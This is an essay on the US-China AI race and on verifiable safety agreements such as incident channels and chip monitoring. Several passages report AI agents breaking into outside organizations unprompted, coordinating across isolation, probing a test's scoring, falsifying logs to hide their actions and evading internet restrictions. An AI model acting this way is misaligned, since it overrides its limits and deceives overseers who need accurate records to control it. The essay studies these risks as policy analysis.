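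In a long competition, information about rivals usually helps, because each firm can respond when it sees the other speed up. If firms can hide their newest models for long enough, they may stop holding back. In Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin* (2026), where stopping is permanent, slow detection or low trust can keep both firms going until disaster is certain. Armstrong and colleagues' warning about information is a poor guide to a competition that lasts for years, because the teams in their model choose once and can't react.

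Competition can also cause delay. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, find that firms may deploy too early because they want a first-mover advantage, or too late because they are waiting to learn from a rival's mistakes. Such waiting is hard to find in the AI industry of 2026.

### The incidents of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking skills when many of them, without being asked to, broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. They seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test's scoring worked.

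Anthropic had similar failures. On 30 July, it disclosed that Claude models had breached three organizations, and it traced the breaches to badly configured cybersecurity tests going back to April (Anadolu Agency, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*). One model published a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, calls the Anthropic incidents less severe than the Hugging Face attack but says every frontier company should act as if that attack had happened to it. He fears that within six to 12 months a more capable but equally misaligned swarm could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He also worries that AI has begun to speed up its own development, which could outpace people's ability to understand and control it. He thinks an extra year or two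 of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk.

These incidents show that American companies were building agents they couldn't reliably contain. They are weaker evidence that competition was to blame, because a company with no rivals could also configure a test badly.

OpenAI reported in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it had paused reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for successful actions) for two weeks on models meant for release. It kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. Six days later, it began releasing GPT-6 Astra, the first model it had rated "Critical" for hacking ability. Anthropic reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted external hacking tests and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

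In September OpenAI stopped again after an agent got around its internet restrictions during training. Reuters (2026), in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*, cited a Wall Street Journal report that the company had also dropped plans to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. The model had not reliably stayed within the limits its testers set.

So companies can pause while their rivals continue, contrary to the bleakest accounts of an AI race. But the August pauses were short and came only after something had gone wrong. They also gave up little of a six- or seven-month lead over China. Two weeks can matter much more when a company's American competitors are about to release something similar.

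Anthropic had already made its restraint depend on its competitors. *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (Semafor, 2026) reported that a new version of the company's safety policy, in force since 24 February, dropped its promise to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. The company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This resembles Armstrong and colleagues' model, in which a team with no lead takes no precautions. Anthropic still paused some work in August, which was more than the new policy required.

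### China or American competitors

In the race model, the leader's safety depends on its gap to the nearest competitor, and the closest competitors of each leading American company are other American companies. Suppose the best American company has a capability of 1.0, the second-best 0.9 and the best Chinese lab 0.6, with e = 0.5 throughout. The leader's safety is then 0.1 ÷ 0.5 = 0.2. If export controls push the Chinese lab down to 0.3, the leader's safety is still 0.2. If the two American companies instead agree to act as one, their nearest competitor is the Chinese lab, and safety rises to 0.4 ÷ 0.5 = 0.8.

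A national lead does little for safety unless American companies can stop competing with one another long enough to use it. If they can, controls that slow China still help, because they give the companies more time.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) finds that when there are more than a certain number of firms, they keep racing even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them. A firm that drops out would still suffer from a rival's catastrophe, so it might as well try to win. The University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* reports another finding from the same paper. If one firm can convincingly commit to going slower and spending more on safety, its competitors should slow down too.

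*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) tries to calculate how much of the haste comes from commercial rivalry. It models three labs in the period between AI that automates machine-learning engineering and AI that outperforms human scientists in every field. If the labs race, they get through this period in 18 months with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. If a common rule limits how much computing each may use to make models more capable, the period lasts 69 months and the chance falls to 4.1 per cent.

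These outcomes differ because each lab wants to win a commercial prize and ignores the harm that its own speed may do to the others. Removing the commercial contest first closes more than 90 per cent of the gap in risk, but its share depends on which of the two causes is removed first. Averaged over both orders, the contest accounts for 65 per cent of the gap. That average falls to 44 per cent if the chance of catastrophe from racing is 25 per cent.

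These percentages are illustrative. Gan took the 18 months and the 75 per cent from another group's scenario, and assumed that racing labs spend half their computing on capability research. He then set the strength of the contest to a level that would explain that choice. His figure for the contest would therefore include the effect of anything else that makes labs hurry, including fear of China. The model shows that commercial rivalry could be enough to cause dangerous haste, but it does not rule out that China plays a part.

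Other evidence also suggests that the pressure on safety comes mainly from competition among the companies. Amodei, who worries about China more than most, says that commercial incentives can spur a race to the bottom. Anthropic weakened its pause commitment when Chinese models were several months behind. Both fit Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh's view that the race is mostly American. Competition with China seems to affect the American government more. The government could make all the companies slow down together, but it fears losing the lead if it does.

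### Safety in Chinese labs

Many Americans think the leading AI should be American partly because they believe Chinese labs are less careful. Anthropic says that, as of 2025, only three of China's 13 top labs had published any safety evaluation results. None had published tests of whether its models could help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

In the best-known comparison, CAISI, the US government's testing office, used a common jailbreak to test how often models complied with openly malicious requests. DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94 per cent of them, and the American models with 8 per cent. Anthropic also cites an April 2026 assessment that it calls independent, in which Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 refused far fewer requests related to mass-casualty weapons than the leading American models did.

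The difference in the CAISI test is too large to dismiss, even though CAISI and Anthropic both have a stake in the result. But R1-0528 dates from May 2025, and one jailbreak can't measure a lab's overall safety practice. The count of published evaluations measures what labs disclose, since a lab may run tests without publishing them. A list of 13 American developers would probably also include some that publish very little.

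All these figures also concern misuse, where a person asks a model for something harmful. The agents that attacked Hugging Face did something harmful nobody had asked for, and they came from an American company with an extensive safety programme. American labs are clearly better at getting their models to refuse dangerous requests, but the evidence doesn't show that they are better at keeping control of their most capable systems, partly because Chinese labs have disclosed so little.

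Weak safeguards in Chinese models are harder to correct once the weights have been released. Chip shortages may make the problem worse, because a Chinese lab that uses most of its chips to serve customers may have few left for testing. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that when few firms compete, giving each firm more resources can lower the risk, because it can then do safety work alongside capability research. But in their model of competition, extra resources also bring AGI sooner, so the finding is a weak argument for selling Chinese labs more chips.

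China regulates AI more than people assume when they contrast careful American companies with reckless Chinese ones. Its Interim Measures for generative AI, in force since August 2023, require companies to complete a security assessment and register with the authorities before offering the public a service that could influence opinion. Developers must also label AI-generated content. In July 2026 China added rules for AI services that imitate people. *ByteDance and Alibaba to disable humanlike AI custom agents as new rules loom*, in the South China Morning Post (2026), describes two large companies switching off products before the rules took effect.

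These rules are compulsory, but they mostly serve political control and consumer protection. The 2023 measures forbid content that threatens state power and exempt research that a company doesn't offer to the public. A model could satisfy the censors and still be good at hacking or designing weapons, and an accident like the one at OpenAI could happen in a Chinese lab before any public release. China regulates its AI companies and is still in the competition, but it hasn't shown that its rules would prevent a catastrophe.

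### China as a reason not to regulate

Amodei published his call for pacing on 12 September 2026, and President Trump rejected it the next day. *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (Superville and Tang, 2026) reports that Trump accepted the need for some regulation but gave no details, blamed "negative forces" for the warnings, and said he didn't want to give up the American edge over China. He also said winning would help deal with the risks. A day later he called the concerns "a hoax", according to The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*.

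House Speaker Mike Johnson was more open to rules. Republic World's *US Must Beat China In AI Race, Regulation Can Wait* quotes him as wanting "some guardrails, some safety measures", provided the United States didn't lose its edge over China.

Fear of China is a serious argument against rules that would greatly slow American research, because Chinese labs would keep working, but it is a poor argument against safety rules in general. A rule requiring an extra month of testing before each release would delay every new American model by a month, but the delay wouldn't grow from one model to the next. A seven-month lead would shrink to about six months and stay there. Chinese labs would also have to wait longer to learn from the new models.

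An American lead in AI might help with some risks, such as a Chinese attack with better hacking tools. But a lead does not by itself make an American model obey its owner, and the United States was ahead when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

Trump and his allies also doubt the companies' motives. Trump asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that could bankrupt them. David Sacks, his former AI adviser, thinks they want rules that would hold back newer competitors. Sacks told them they could slow down without anyone's permission if their unreleased models were frightening enough. He also noted that a damaging cyberattack would expose them to huge liability claims.

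Sacks is right that a company can stop by itself, as OpenAI and Anthropic showed in August. But a company that stops alone may lose customers to those that continue. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues argue that companies might want rules even if they are neither altruistic nor trying to shut out newcomers, because a common rule lets every firm spend more on safety without falling behind its rivals. The companies could still write the rule to suit themselves, so their support for regulation is no reason to accept the rules they draft.

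On 29 September six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to safety controls and audits. Gan points out that the accord sets no penalties and no limit on speed. In his model such an agreement doesn't slow the race, because each lab still gains just as much from going faster. Requiring every lab to spend a quarter of its computing on safety would lower the model's chance of catastrophe only from 75 to about 54 per cent if the labs kept racing. The accord's audits may catch mistakes like those of the summer, but a company that takes longer over its next model still risks being overtaken by its American competitors.

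## What the two governments could agree on, and how it could be checked

The case for dialogue rests on dangers that hurt both countries whichever is ahead. Even a strict American safety law would leave the United States exposed to accidents in Chinese labs, and China is just as exposed to accidents in American ones. An agent that escapes its developer's control can break into computers anywhere. Criminals and terrorists can use models from either country against the other. A government that finds foreign software in its power grid may mistake a lab's accident for an attack.

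AI agents from both countries have already acted outside the limits of safety tests. The German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety* (2026) lists Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, alongside models from the US companies OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks any talks are complicated by China being close enough to believe it can catch up, according to VOA. He still expects dialogue to help each government understand the risks. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University would start with a conversation about how each country sees the dangers and what it can do at home to reduce them. This is a modest aim, but it doesn't require either country to give up any of its technology.

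### The nuclear precedent

In *The Path to AI Arms Control*, Kissinger and Allison (2023) argue that the United States and the Soviet Union found "islands of shared interests" while each was still trying to win. Neither wanted other countries or terrorists to get nuclear weapons, so they told each other how they guarded their own. They banned atmospheric nuclear tests to protect their citizens from fallout, and agreed informally not to interfere with each other's surveillance. Later treaties limited missile defences and launchers.

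Kissinger and Allison expect proposals to pause or abolish AI, or to put a global body in charge of it, to fail. No great power, they write, has ever forgone a technology that a competitor might use to threaten its survival. In 1946, for example, Moscow refused a US proposal to hand all nuclear weapons to a United Nations authority. Kissinger and Allison instead proposed a private conversation between the two presidents, followed by an advisory group of scientists and eventually formal negotiations.

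They also concede that AI is harder to control than nuclear weapons. Governments built the bomb, but private companies build AI and may give national interests too little weight. Advances in AI happen in people's minds, so they are harder to observe than missiles, which inspectors can count. Nuclear arms control also took decades. The first limits on missile launchers came in 1972, 23 years after the first Soviet bomb, and there isn't that much time to agree on controls for AI.

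Governments can deal with the first difference by making companies report to them. The second matters less for training than Kissinger and Allison suggest, because a frontier model needs thousands of specialised chips and a great deal of electricity. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, calls computing power detectable and quantifiable, unlike data and algorithms. But once a model exists, anyone with the file can copy it. Nobody has a good answer to the problem of speed.

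Secrecy is another obstacle. In 2019 Kissinger himself doubted that AI arms control would work, saying that "the other side's ignorance is one of your best weapons" (MIT Technology Review, *AI arms control may not be possible, warns Henry Kissinger*, 2019). Yang (2026), in *US, China should treat AI risk like a pathogen, not a missile*, writes that a handful of states keep nuclear weapons in known places under a chain of command, while most AI risk lies outside such control. The nuclear comparison is therefore a poor guide to numerical limits and is most useful for the early, modest measures, such as hotlines and advice on preventing accidents.

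### How much trust each agreement needs

Suppose an agreement is worth G to a country if both sides keep it, and costs that country L if it keeps its word while the other cheats. If p is the chance that the other complies, signing is worthwhile when pG is greater than (1 − p)L, which means

p > L ÷ (G + L)

With invented numbers, an agreement to warn each other of accidents might have G = 10 and L = 1, because a country loses little by sending warnings and getting none back. It needs only a 9 per cent chance of compliance. A limit on training might have G = 10 and L = 30, because a country that cheated could pull far ahead, so it needs a 75 per cent chance. Verification can lower L by exposing cheating early. If inspectors caught the cheating after a third of the damage was done, L would be 10 and the required chance would fall to 50 per cent.

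The table ranks five possible agreements, starting with the one that needs the least trust.

| Agreement | What the two exchange | What the US gains | What China gains | What could leak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident channel | Warnings and technical details | Notice of Chinese accidents | Notice of American accidents | How an agent works, and weak points in the victim's network |
| Human control of nuclear and other major military decisions | Promises and definitions | Less risk from a Chinese military that automates to act faster | Less risk from an American military with better AI | Very little |
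| Testing methods | Procedures and some results | Safer Chinese models | Experience from labs at the frontier | Ways to bring out a model's dangerous abilities |
| Action against misuse by third parties | Signs of criminal or terrorist activity | Fewer attacks that use Chinese open-weight models | Fewer attacks that use American models | Intelligence sources and unrepaired software flaws |
| Limits on training | Lists of chips and access to data centres | Time for safety work | Protection from a runaway American lead | Security arrangements, chip designs, even model weights |

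### An agent in a hospital

The model for an incident channel is the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis had shown how slowly their diplomats communicated. Lawfare recounts that the Soviet embassy gave its urgent messages to a telegraph runner, and that the ambassador could only hope he wouldn't stop on the way. Leaders later used the hotline during the Six-Day War and other crises.

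The United States and China have had a hotline since 1998 and a military telephone link since 2008. American officials reportedly used the military link to reassure China during a war scare in 2020. But according to UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication*, Beijing suspended a hotline in August 2022 after the American politician Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan, and contacts stayed limited even after the two countries agreed in 2023 to restore it. A government could therefore close an AI channel when both needed it most.

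Suppose an American company is testing an agent overnight, and the agent breaks into the network of a hospital in Guangzhou. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) describes a similar case from June 2026, in which an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of Australia's Medicare statistics service, though the company found no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records.

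At first, the American company may be the only one able to recognise the intruder as its own agent. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would first need a domestic system requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents. Companies should have to report as soon as they suspect an escape, because proof may take too long. The agents that attacked Hugging Face, for example, falsified logs to hide what they had done.

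**The threshold.** Triolo thinks a likely trigger for a warning is an agent getting unauthorised access to computers in either country. By that standard, Washington would warn Beijing as soon as it learned that the agent was in the hospital's network. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the two governments to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, so the warning might come only after the hospital's systems had failed. The lower threshold would give the hospital time to disconnect its machines but would also produce many trivial warnings. A sensible compromise would be to warn of any unauthorised access to hospitals, power stations and other critical services and, for other systems, to wait for signs of harm.

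**The recipient.** Yang writes that, by several accounts, the present channel is an open line between Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng. Neither man is in a position to isolate a hospital server in the middle of the night. Triolo expects the channel to need dedicated technical staff, perhaps at existing AI safety institutions. Engineers on duty in each capital could handle such an incident and inform their ministers. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, would have the two countries' leaders brought in quickly if an incident affected nuclear command systems or similarly critical infrastructure.

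The hospital may not be able to tell whether an intruding agent escaped by accident or was sent to attack it. Chinese technicians can test the American warning by checking whether the network addresses and accounts it names appear in the hospital's logs, and whether the intrusion stops when the company says it has shut the agent down. If they find a hidden way back into the network that the warning left out, they have reason to be suspicious. An attacker could send a false warning as cover, but a convincing one would help the hospital remove the attacker.

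Suppose Chinese officials initially think an accident and an attack are equally likely, and expect a full warning after 80 per cent of accidents but only 5 per cent of attacks.

chance of an accident if a warning arrives = 0.80 ÷ (0.80 + 0.05) = 94 per cent

chance of an accident if none arrives = 0.20 ÷ (0.20 + 0.95) = 17 per cent

These numbers are invented too, but they illustrate a danger of having a channel. Once Beijing expects warnings, silence looks like evidence of an attack, even if the American company just hasn't noticed that its agent is missing. The channel therefore has to carry questions as well as warnings, and China should ask before it concludes anything.

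In a Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article summarised by EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche says the two countries lack shared criteria for a warning and a common understanding of how to respond to one. They could agree in advance that the country receiving a warning will not retaliate for a fixed number of hours while the country that sent it helps to clean up. Triolo thinks the channel's survival will depend on how well it protects sensitive information, so a warning should describe what the agent did on the hospital's network without explaining how the company trained it.

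A channel between governments would be much less useful if a criminal in a third country had built the agent on an open-weight model. No American or Chinese company would have the logs, and each government could only say that the agent wasn't its own. Yang wants an early-warning system for AI partly because dangerous abilities spread widely.

### Human control of weapons

In November 2024 Xi Jinping and President Biden agreed that people, not AI, should decide whether to use nuclear weapons. Brookings' *How unchecked AI could trigger a nuclear war* traces the groundwork to the institution's five years of Track 2 talks with Tsinghua University in Beijing. Neither country can check the promise by inspecting the other's command system. But each has good reason to keep it, because a government that let software launch its missiles would endanger itself.

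The two governments could next agree to involve people in early-warning systems, which alert leaders to incoming missiles. *Artificial intelligence and the future of strategic stability* suggests such an agreement as a confidence-building measure, a Cold War term for a step that reduces the risk of accidental war. Involving people at this stage would matter because a president who makes the final decision can still start a war over a false alarm.

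A promise about other major military operations is harder to rely on. VOA reports that no written statement from the talks includes the understanding Bessent described after the Shenzhen meeting. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council says China's military wants AI to speed up its decisions so that it can act before its adversaries. He worries that, without clear limits, commanders under pressure will come to rely on AI recommendations.

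A useful agreement would name the decisions that people must make, such as opening fire on another country's forces, and require that they have enough time and information to refuse. If it required only that a person be "involved", an officer with ten seconds to approve a list of targets would qualify. The two militaries could discuss such definitions without revealing their software. They would still be tempted to cheat if machines proved much faster in battle, so this promise needs more trust than the nuclear one.

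### What rivals can teach each other

In the early 1960s, the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, locks that prevent anyone from setting off a nuclear weapon without authorization. It could share them safely because the locks were simple enough to explain without revealing how the weapons worked, and sharing them was in its interest because a Soviet accident could have started a war.

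Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, assess areas of safety research by whether cooperation would make AI more capable everywhere, help the rival catch up, expose secrets, or give the rival a chance to do harm. Safety research can make AI more capable. For example, training a model on people's judgements of its answers makes it better behaved, but also more useful.

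They judge verification research and shared protocols the most suitable areas. Verification usually confirms what someone already claims about a model or data centre, so it reveals little new information. A rival might hide a flaw in a jointly designed device so that it can cheat later, so they suggest publishing the designs and paying outsiders to find such flaws. Protocols could include a common definition of an AI incident or a standard for protecting model weights. Experts can write these from shared knowledge, though governments may try to shape a standard to favour their own companies.

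Shared computing facilities and joint evaluations are riskier. A cluster of chips that runs safety experiments can also train a better model. Evaluators try to get the best performance out of a model, and their techniques can improve it permanently. For example, researchers found that telling a model to "think step by step" greatly improved its results on many tasks, and some developers later built that instruction into their products. A test of a model's biological weapons capabilities can also show a rival what its model still needs to learn.

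This complicates Bessent's plan to exchange testing methods, but some testing work is safe to share. The governments could compare when companies should test, how to keep an agent inside its test environment, and how to keep test questions out of a model's training data. They could withhold their methods for drawing out hacking skills and their test questions about weapons. Chan likewise suggests starting with technical information that reveals nothing sensitive.

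China would probably learn more from such an exchange, because American companies have more experience with the most capable models. The United States would gain if Chinese labs then tested their models better before publishing weights that nobody can withdraw. American testers can already examine those weights without Beijing's permission, so they could check whether the exchange had helped.

### Criminals and terrorists

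Both governments want to keep AI away from people who might use it against them. Before the September summit, Bessent said the two sides had discussed cyberattacks by non-state actors, according to Arab 48, an Arabic-language news site. The two governments have also agreed to work together against cryptocurrency money laundering, which suggests they can sometimes cooperate against criminals despite their rivalry.

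The Strategist's *AI, arms control and the new cold war* proposes adding AI to the work of the Australia Group, whose member countries coordinate export controls on ingredients and equipment for chemical and biological weapons. The members would extend those controls to language models that could help someone build such a weapon. But China isn't a member, and export controls do little to restrict a model that anyone can download.

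Any serious agreement on misuse would have to cover open-weight models, and it would restrict China more because most of the leading ones are Chinese. Beijing would probably resist a ban, but it might accept a common test of whether a model can help someone make biological weapons, to be run before a company publishes the model's weights. The test would protect China too, because criminals there can download the same files.

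Sharing intelligence requires more trust. A warning about a hacking group may reveal how the sender was watching it, and a government that learns of an unpatched software flaw could exploit it. Each government may also suspect the other of protecting some of its own hackers. The two could start with individual warnings that the recipient can check, and share more only if those prove accurate.

### Counting chips

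A limit on training would bar companies in both countries from using more than a set amount of computing to train a model. Supporters of a lead have a reason to object even if nobody cheats, because once American companies reached the limit, Chinese labs could catch up, perhaps within a year given the present gap. Washington would be giving up some of its lead in return for time.

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) divides the work of checking such a limit into tracking new chips, finding existing ones, and monitoring known data centres. Tracking new chips is feasible because few companies can make them or their essential parts. Inspectors could follow each chip from the factory to a registered data centre. Under this scheme, any factory that inspectors couldn't track would have to stop production. Beijing would hardly accept a shutdown of the factories that supply Huawei,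 so it would have to let inspectors into them.

Verification is weakest for existing chips. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, but has matched only about 15 per cent of the total to specific buildings. Hundreds of thousands, and perhaps millions, have no known owner. A complete Chinese declaration would also have to include smuggled chips, which would give American prosecutors evidence of smuggling.

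Satellites reliably find data centres that use more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, mainly by spotting their cooling equipment. They may miss smaller ones. A hidden site with 9,000 H100s would use less power than that, but could repeat the training of DeepSeek's V3 in 13 days. Today's frontier models need far more chips, so a limit near the frontier would be easier to enforce than a low one. Enforcement would get harder as better methods let developers train capable models with fewer chips.

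Signal delays offer a way to check where a registered chip is. A trusted server sends the chip a message and times the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so

greatest possible distance in kilometres = 200 × delay in milliseconds ÷ 2

If a chip responds to a server in Singapore within 5 milliseconds, it is at most 500 kilometres away and can't be in Shenzhen, which is about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore. The chip must hold a secret key so that another machine can't respond in its place. The method doesn't show who is using the chip, since a company in Shenzhen could be renting it. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) calls the technique novel but not invasive, and rates remote video inspections as relatively established but more intrusive.

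### Inspecting data centres and labs

Even when inspectors know where the chips are, they still have to find out what the chips are computing. One method is to audit chip-hours much as an accountant audits a company's books. A data centre with 10,000 chips has 7.2 million chip-hours available in a 30-day month. If the operator can explain only 4.4 million, the other 2.8 million would be enough to train V3 again. Power meters can show whether the chips were idle during the unexplained hours, and inspectors can rerun parts of the declared work to see if they get the same results.

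Power use alone isn't enough to distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as a climate simulation. Ansari reports that software that also looks at network traffic and chip activity has identified AI training with 95 per cent accuracy, but only where the operator wasn't trying to deceive it. Even that accuracy would produce many false alarms. If 10 of 1,000 jobs were secret training runs and the software was 95 per cent accurate for every kind of job, it would flag about 59 jobs, of which about 50 would be innocent.

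A meter inside each chip could give a much better count. In one design, a chip contains 10,000 small security blocks that together take up less than 1 per cent of its area. They hold an allowance that shrinks as the chip calculates, and the chip needs a new licence when the allowance runs out. Ansari found no working prototype. He cites an estimate that development would take 18 months to four years, and that the chips would take another four years to become widespread enough. On that timeline, if work began in January 2027, the meters would be ready sometime between mid-2032 and the end of 2034 for use in a treaty.

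*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper by researchers at RAND and elsewhere, proposes using devices outside the chip to check hardware that data centres already own. Some would intercept the data that passes between chips, and others would measure power use. Many of these devices still need to be built and tested, and until the research advances, a determined state could probably get around both these devices and the meters inside chips.

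| Method | What it checks | State of readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Remote video inspection | Whether declared chips are where they should be | Relatively established |
| Cloud companies' billing records | How much computing customers use | Ready, but only for companies that cooperate |
| Whistleblower programmes | Hidden sites and false declarations | Ready, but with unclear effectiveness |
| Satellite surveillance | Undeclared data centres | Reliable only above 10 megawatts |
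| Signal delays | A chip's approximate location | Novel |
| Devices attached to chips | What the chips compute | Needs substantial research |
| Meters inside chips | Total computing | Five and a half to eight years from widespread use |

Embedded evaluators are outside experts who work inside a lab. They could check things that hardware can't, such as whether a company tested its model honestly. Dario Amodei proposed such evaluators for frontier companies in his September essay on pacing. Britain's AI Security Institute already tests some models before release by agreement with their developers, so evaluation by a friendly government is practical now.

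An American evaluator inside DeepSeek, or a Chinese one inside Anthropic, could learn enough to help a competitor, and the host might show the visitor a weaker model than the one it used. Each country could instead embed evaluators in its own companies and send the other country the results, but the recipient would need proof that the evaluators had tested the right model. Baker and colleagues think confidential computing could eventually supply that proof without exposing the model's weights.

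Interviews and whistleblower programmes need no new technology, but they depend on enough people knowing about a violation and being willing to report it. A Chinese engineer would take a far greater risk by reporting one than an American would, so promises of protection would mean little unless the engineer could reach someone outside the state's control.

### If one side cheats

NIPP (2026), published by the National Institute for Public Policy, an American defence think tank, argues that China wants AI arms control because it is behind and because it intends to cheat. It argues that American companies would mostly obey a treaty, since courts enforce the law, while the Chinese Communist Party would make sure that its own side did not. It compares the expected cheating to Germany's evasion of the Treaty of Versailles and to Soviet conduct during the Cold War.

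The risk of undetected cheating is a strong objection to a training limit. An American company would struggle to hide a violation from its employees, journalists and Congress. A Chinese lab acting on government orders could hide one more easily, and the methods that might expose it are mostly unfinished. Until they improve, Washington would have good reason to refuse any limit that would let a country gain a large military advantage by cheating undetected.

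The objection is much weaker against the incident channel. If Beijing never reported a Chinese accident, the United States would be no worse informed than it is today, and it could still use the channel to keep Beijing from mistaking an American accident for an attack. The main risk is that American agencies would rely on the channel so much that they stopped looking for Chinese accidents themselves. The nuclear promise doesn't depend on inspection either, because each government has its own reasons to keep machines from starting a nuclear war. Testing procedures are useful to the government that receives them, even if the government that shared them doesn't follow them.

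Even imperfect verification can be useful for more demanding agreements. No device can withstand every attack by a state, so Ansari recommends devices that reveal tampering, like those international inspectors use to monitor nuclear sites. The United States and the Soviet Union together tried out methods for monitoring nuclear tests in the Joint Verification Experiment, which helped them make progress on arms control. American and Chinese engineers could likewise try out verification methods on a few dozen chips in a neutral country, well before either government had to rely on the results.

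The United States already has a reason to develop some of this technology, because checking where chips are would help it catch smugglers. But China has an equally good reason to distrust a location device that American officials designed to enforce export controls. If the two countries ever want to use such devices to verify a treaty, Chinese engineers will have to be able to inspect the design and test it themselves.

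## What the talks have produced so far

Seven years of talks between the United States and China on AI have produced one specific promise, that people will decide whether to use nuclear weapons, and a plan for a regular dialogue and an incident channel. The other results are general statements about risk. Nothing the two countries have agreed so far would need inspections.

| When and where | Who met | What they put in writing |
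|---|---|---|
| Since 2019, expert talks | Brookings and Tsinghua University | Nothing that binds either government |
| November 2023, Bletchley Park | 28 countries and the European Union | A declaration on AI risks |
| May 2024, Geneva | Officials from both governments | Separate summaries |
| November 2024, Lima | Biden and Xi | A promise about nuclear decisions |
| May 2026, Beijing | Trump and Xi | A Chinese announcement of government talks |
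| September 2026, New York and Washington | Bessent and He Lifeng, then Trump and Xi | Two similar texts on a dialogue and an incident channel |
| November 2026, Shenzhen | Trump and Xi | A Chinese summary that mentions AI safety |

### From expert talks to the nuclear promise

Chinese and American experts began discussing AI before their governments did. In Brookings' *The Beijing Brief* (2026), a participant named Edelman says that Brookings' talks with Tsinghua on AI in national security rest on mutual interest, because the two governments don't trust each other. He says political relations have hampered even these academic exchanges from the start. Brookings credits the talks with preparing the nuclear promise of 2024. Brookings is judging its own project, but the claim is plausible, since experts can spend years on wording that no official has to defend.

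Other experts have found it hard to separate AI from trade. In October 2025, a dialogue on the digital economy produced a consensus text, published by the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations (2026). Both delegations agreed that AI poses systemic risks that no country can handle alone. They also recommended high-level negotiations on tariffs, magnets and the Entity List, which names foreign companies that need a licence to buy American technology.

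Ministers first discussed the dangers of AI together at Bletchley Park in November 2023, when Britain invited China to its AI Safety Summit despite objections from some British politicians. The United States and China both signed a declaration that warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models but didn't oblige them to take any specific action. Later that month, Biden and Xi met at Woodside, California, and agreed that government experts should hold bilateral talks.

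Those experts met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. According to the White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks* (2024), the American delegation came from the White House, the State Department and the Commerce Department. China sent people from six bodies, including the foreign and science ministries, the internet regulator and the Communist Party's foreign affairs office.

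The Americans wanted to talk about advanced AI escaping human control, but the Chinese delegates treated this as an academic worry and soon turned to export controls, according to *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, says in the article that Chinese officials naturally suspect a trap when Americans propose limits on any capability.

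Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* says the conversation drifted into politics and trade because Washington sent technical experts while Beijing sent political and foreign policy officials. The mismatch was probably smaller than that, because the Chinese delegation also included officials from the science and industry ministries. Better-matched delegations might still have argued about politics and trade, since China had a real grievance about chips and no other formal meeting on AI at which to raise it.

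The American summary, kept by the American Presidency Project, calls the discussion "candid and constructive" and says each side explained its approach to AI safety. In its own summary, China protested against American restrictions. There was no second session under Biden. Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) called the results of the official talks modest.

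In Lima in November 2024, after Trump had won the American election, Biden and Xi agreed that humans must control the decision to fire nuclear weapons (Malay Mail, 2026). This still allows AI to be used to analyse radar signals or recommend targets, so *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* is too broad in describing it as an agreement to keep AI out of nuclear command and control.

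Sullivan calls the promise "a breaking of the seal" because it showed that the two governments could agree on something about AI. He says he urged Trump's team to continue the dialogue. But the next formal session came in September 2026, 28 months after Geneva. Over that period OpenAI went from GPT-4o to GPT-6 Astra.

### Beijing, New York and Washington

By early 2026, some well-connected Chinese experts wanted official talks to resume. The newsletter AI Safety in China reports that Zhao Hai of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences called for reviving them at Davos in January. In February, Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, urged cooperation on catastrophic AI risks at the Munich Security Conference. Meanwhile, the White House was accusing Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" efforts to steal American technology, according to the Malay Mail.

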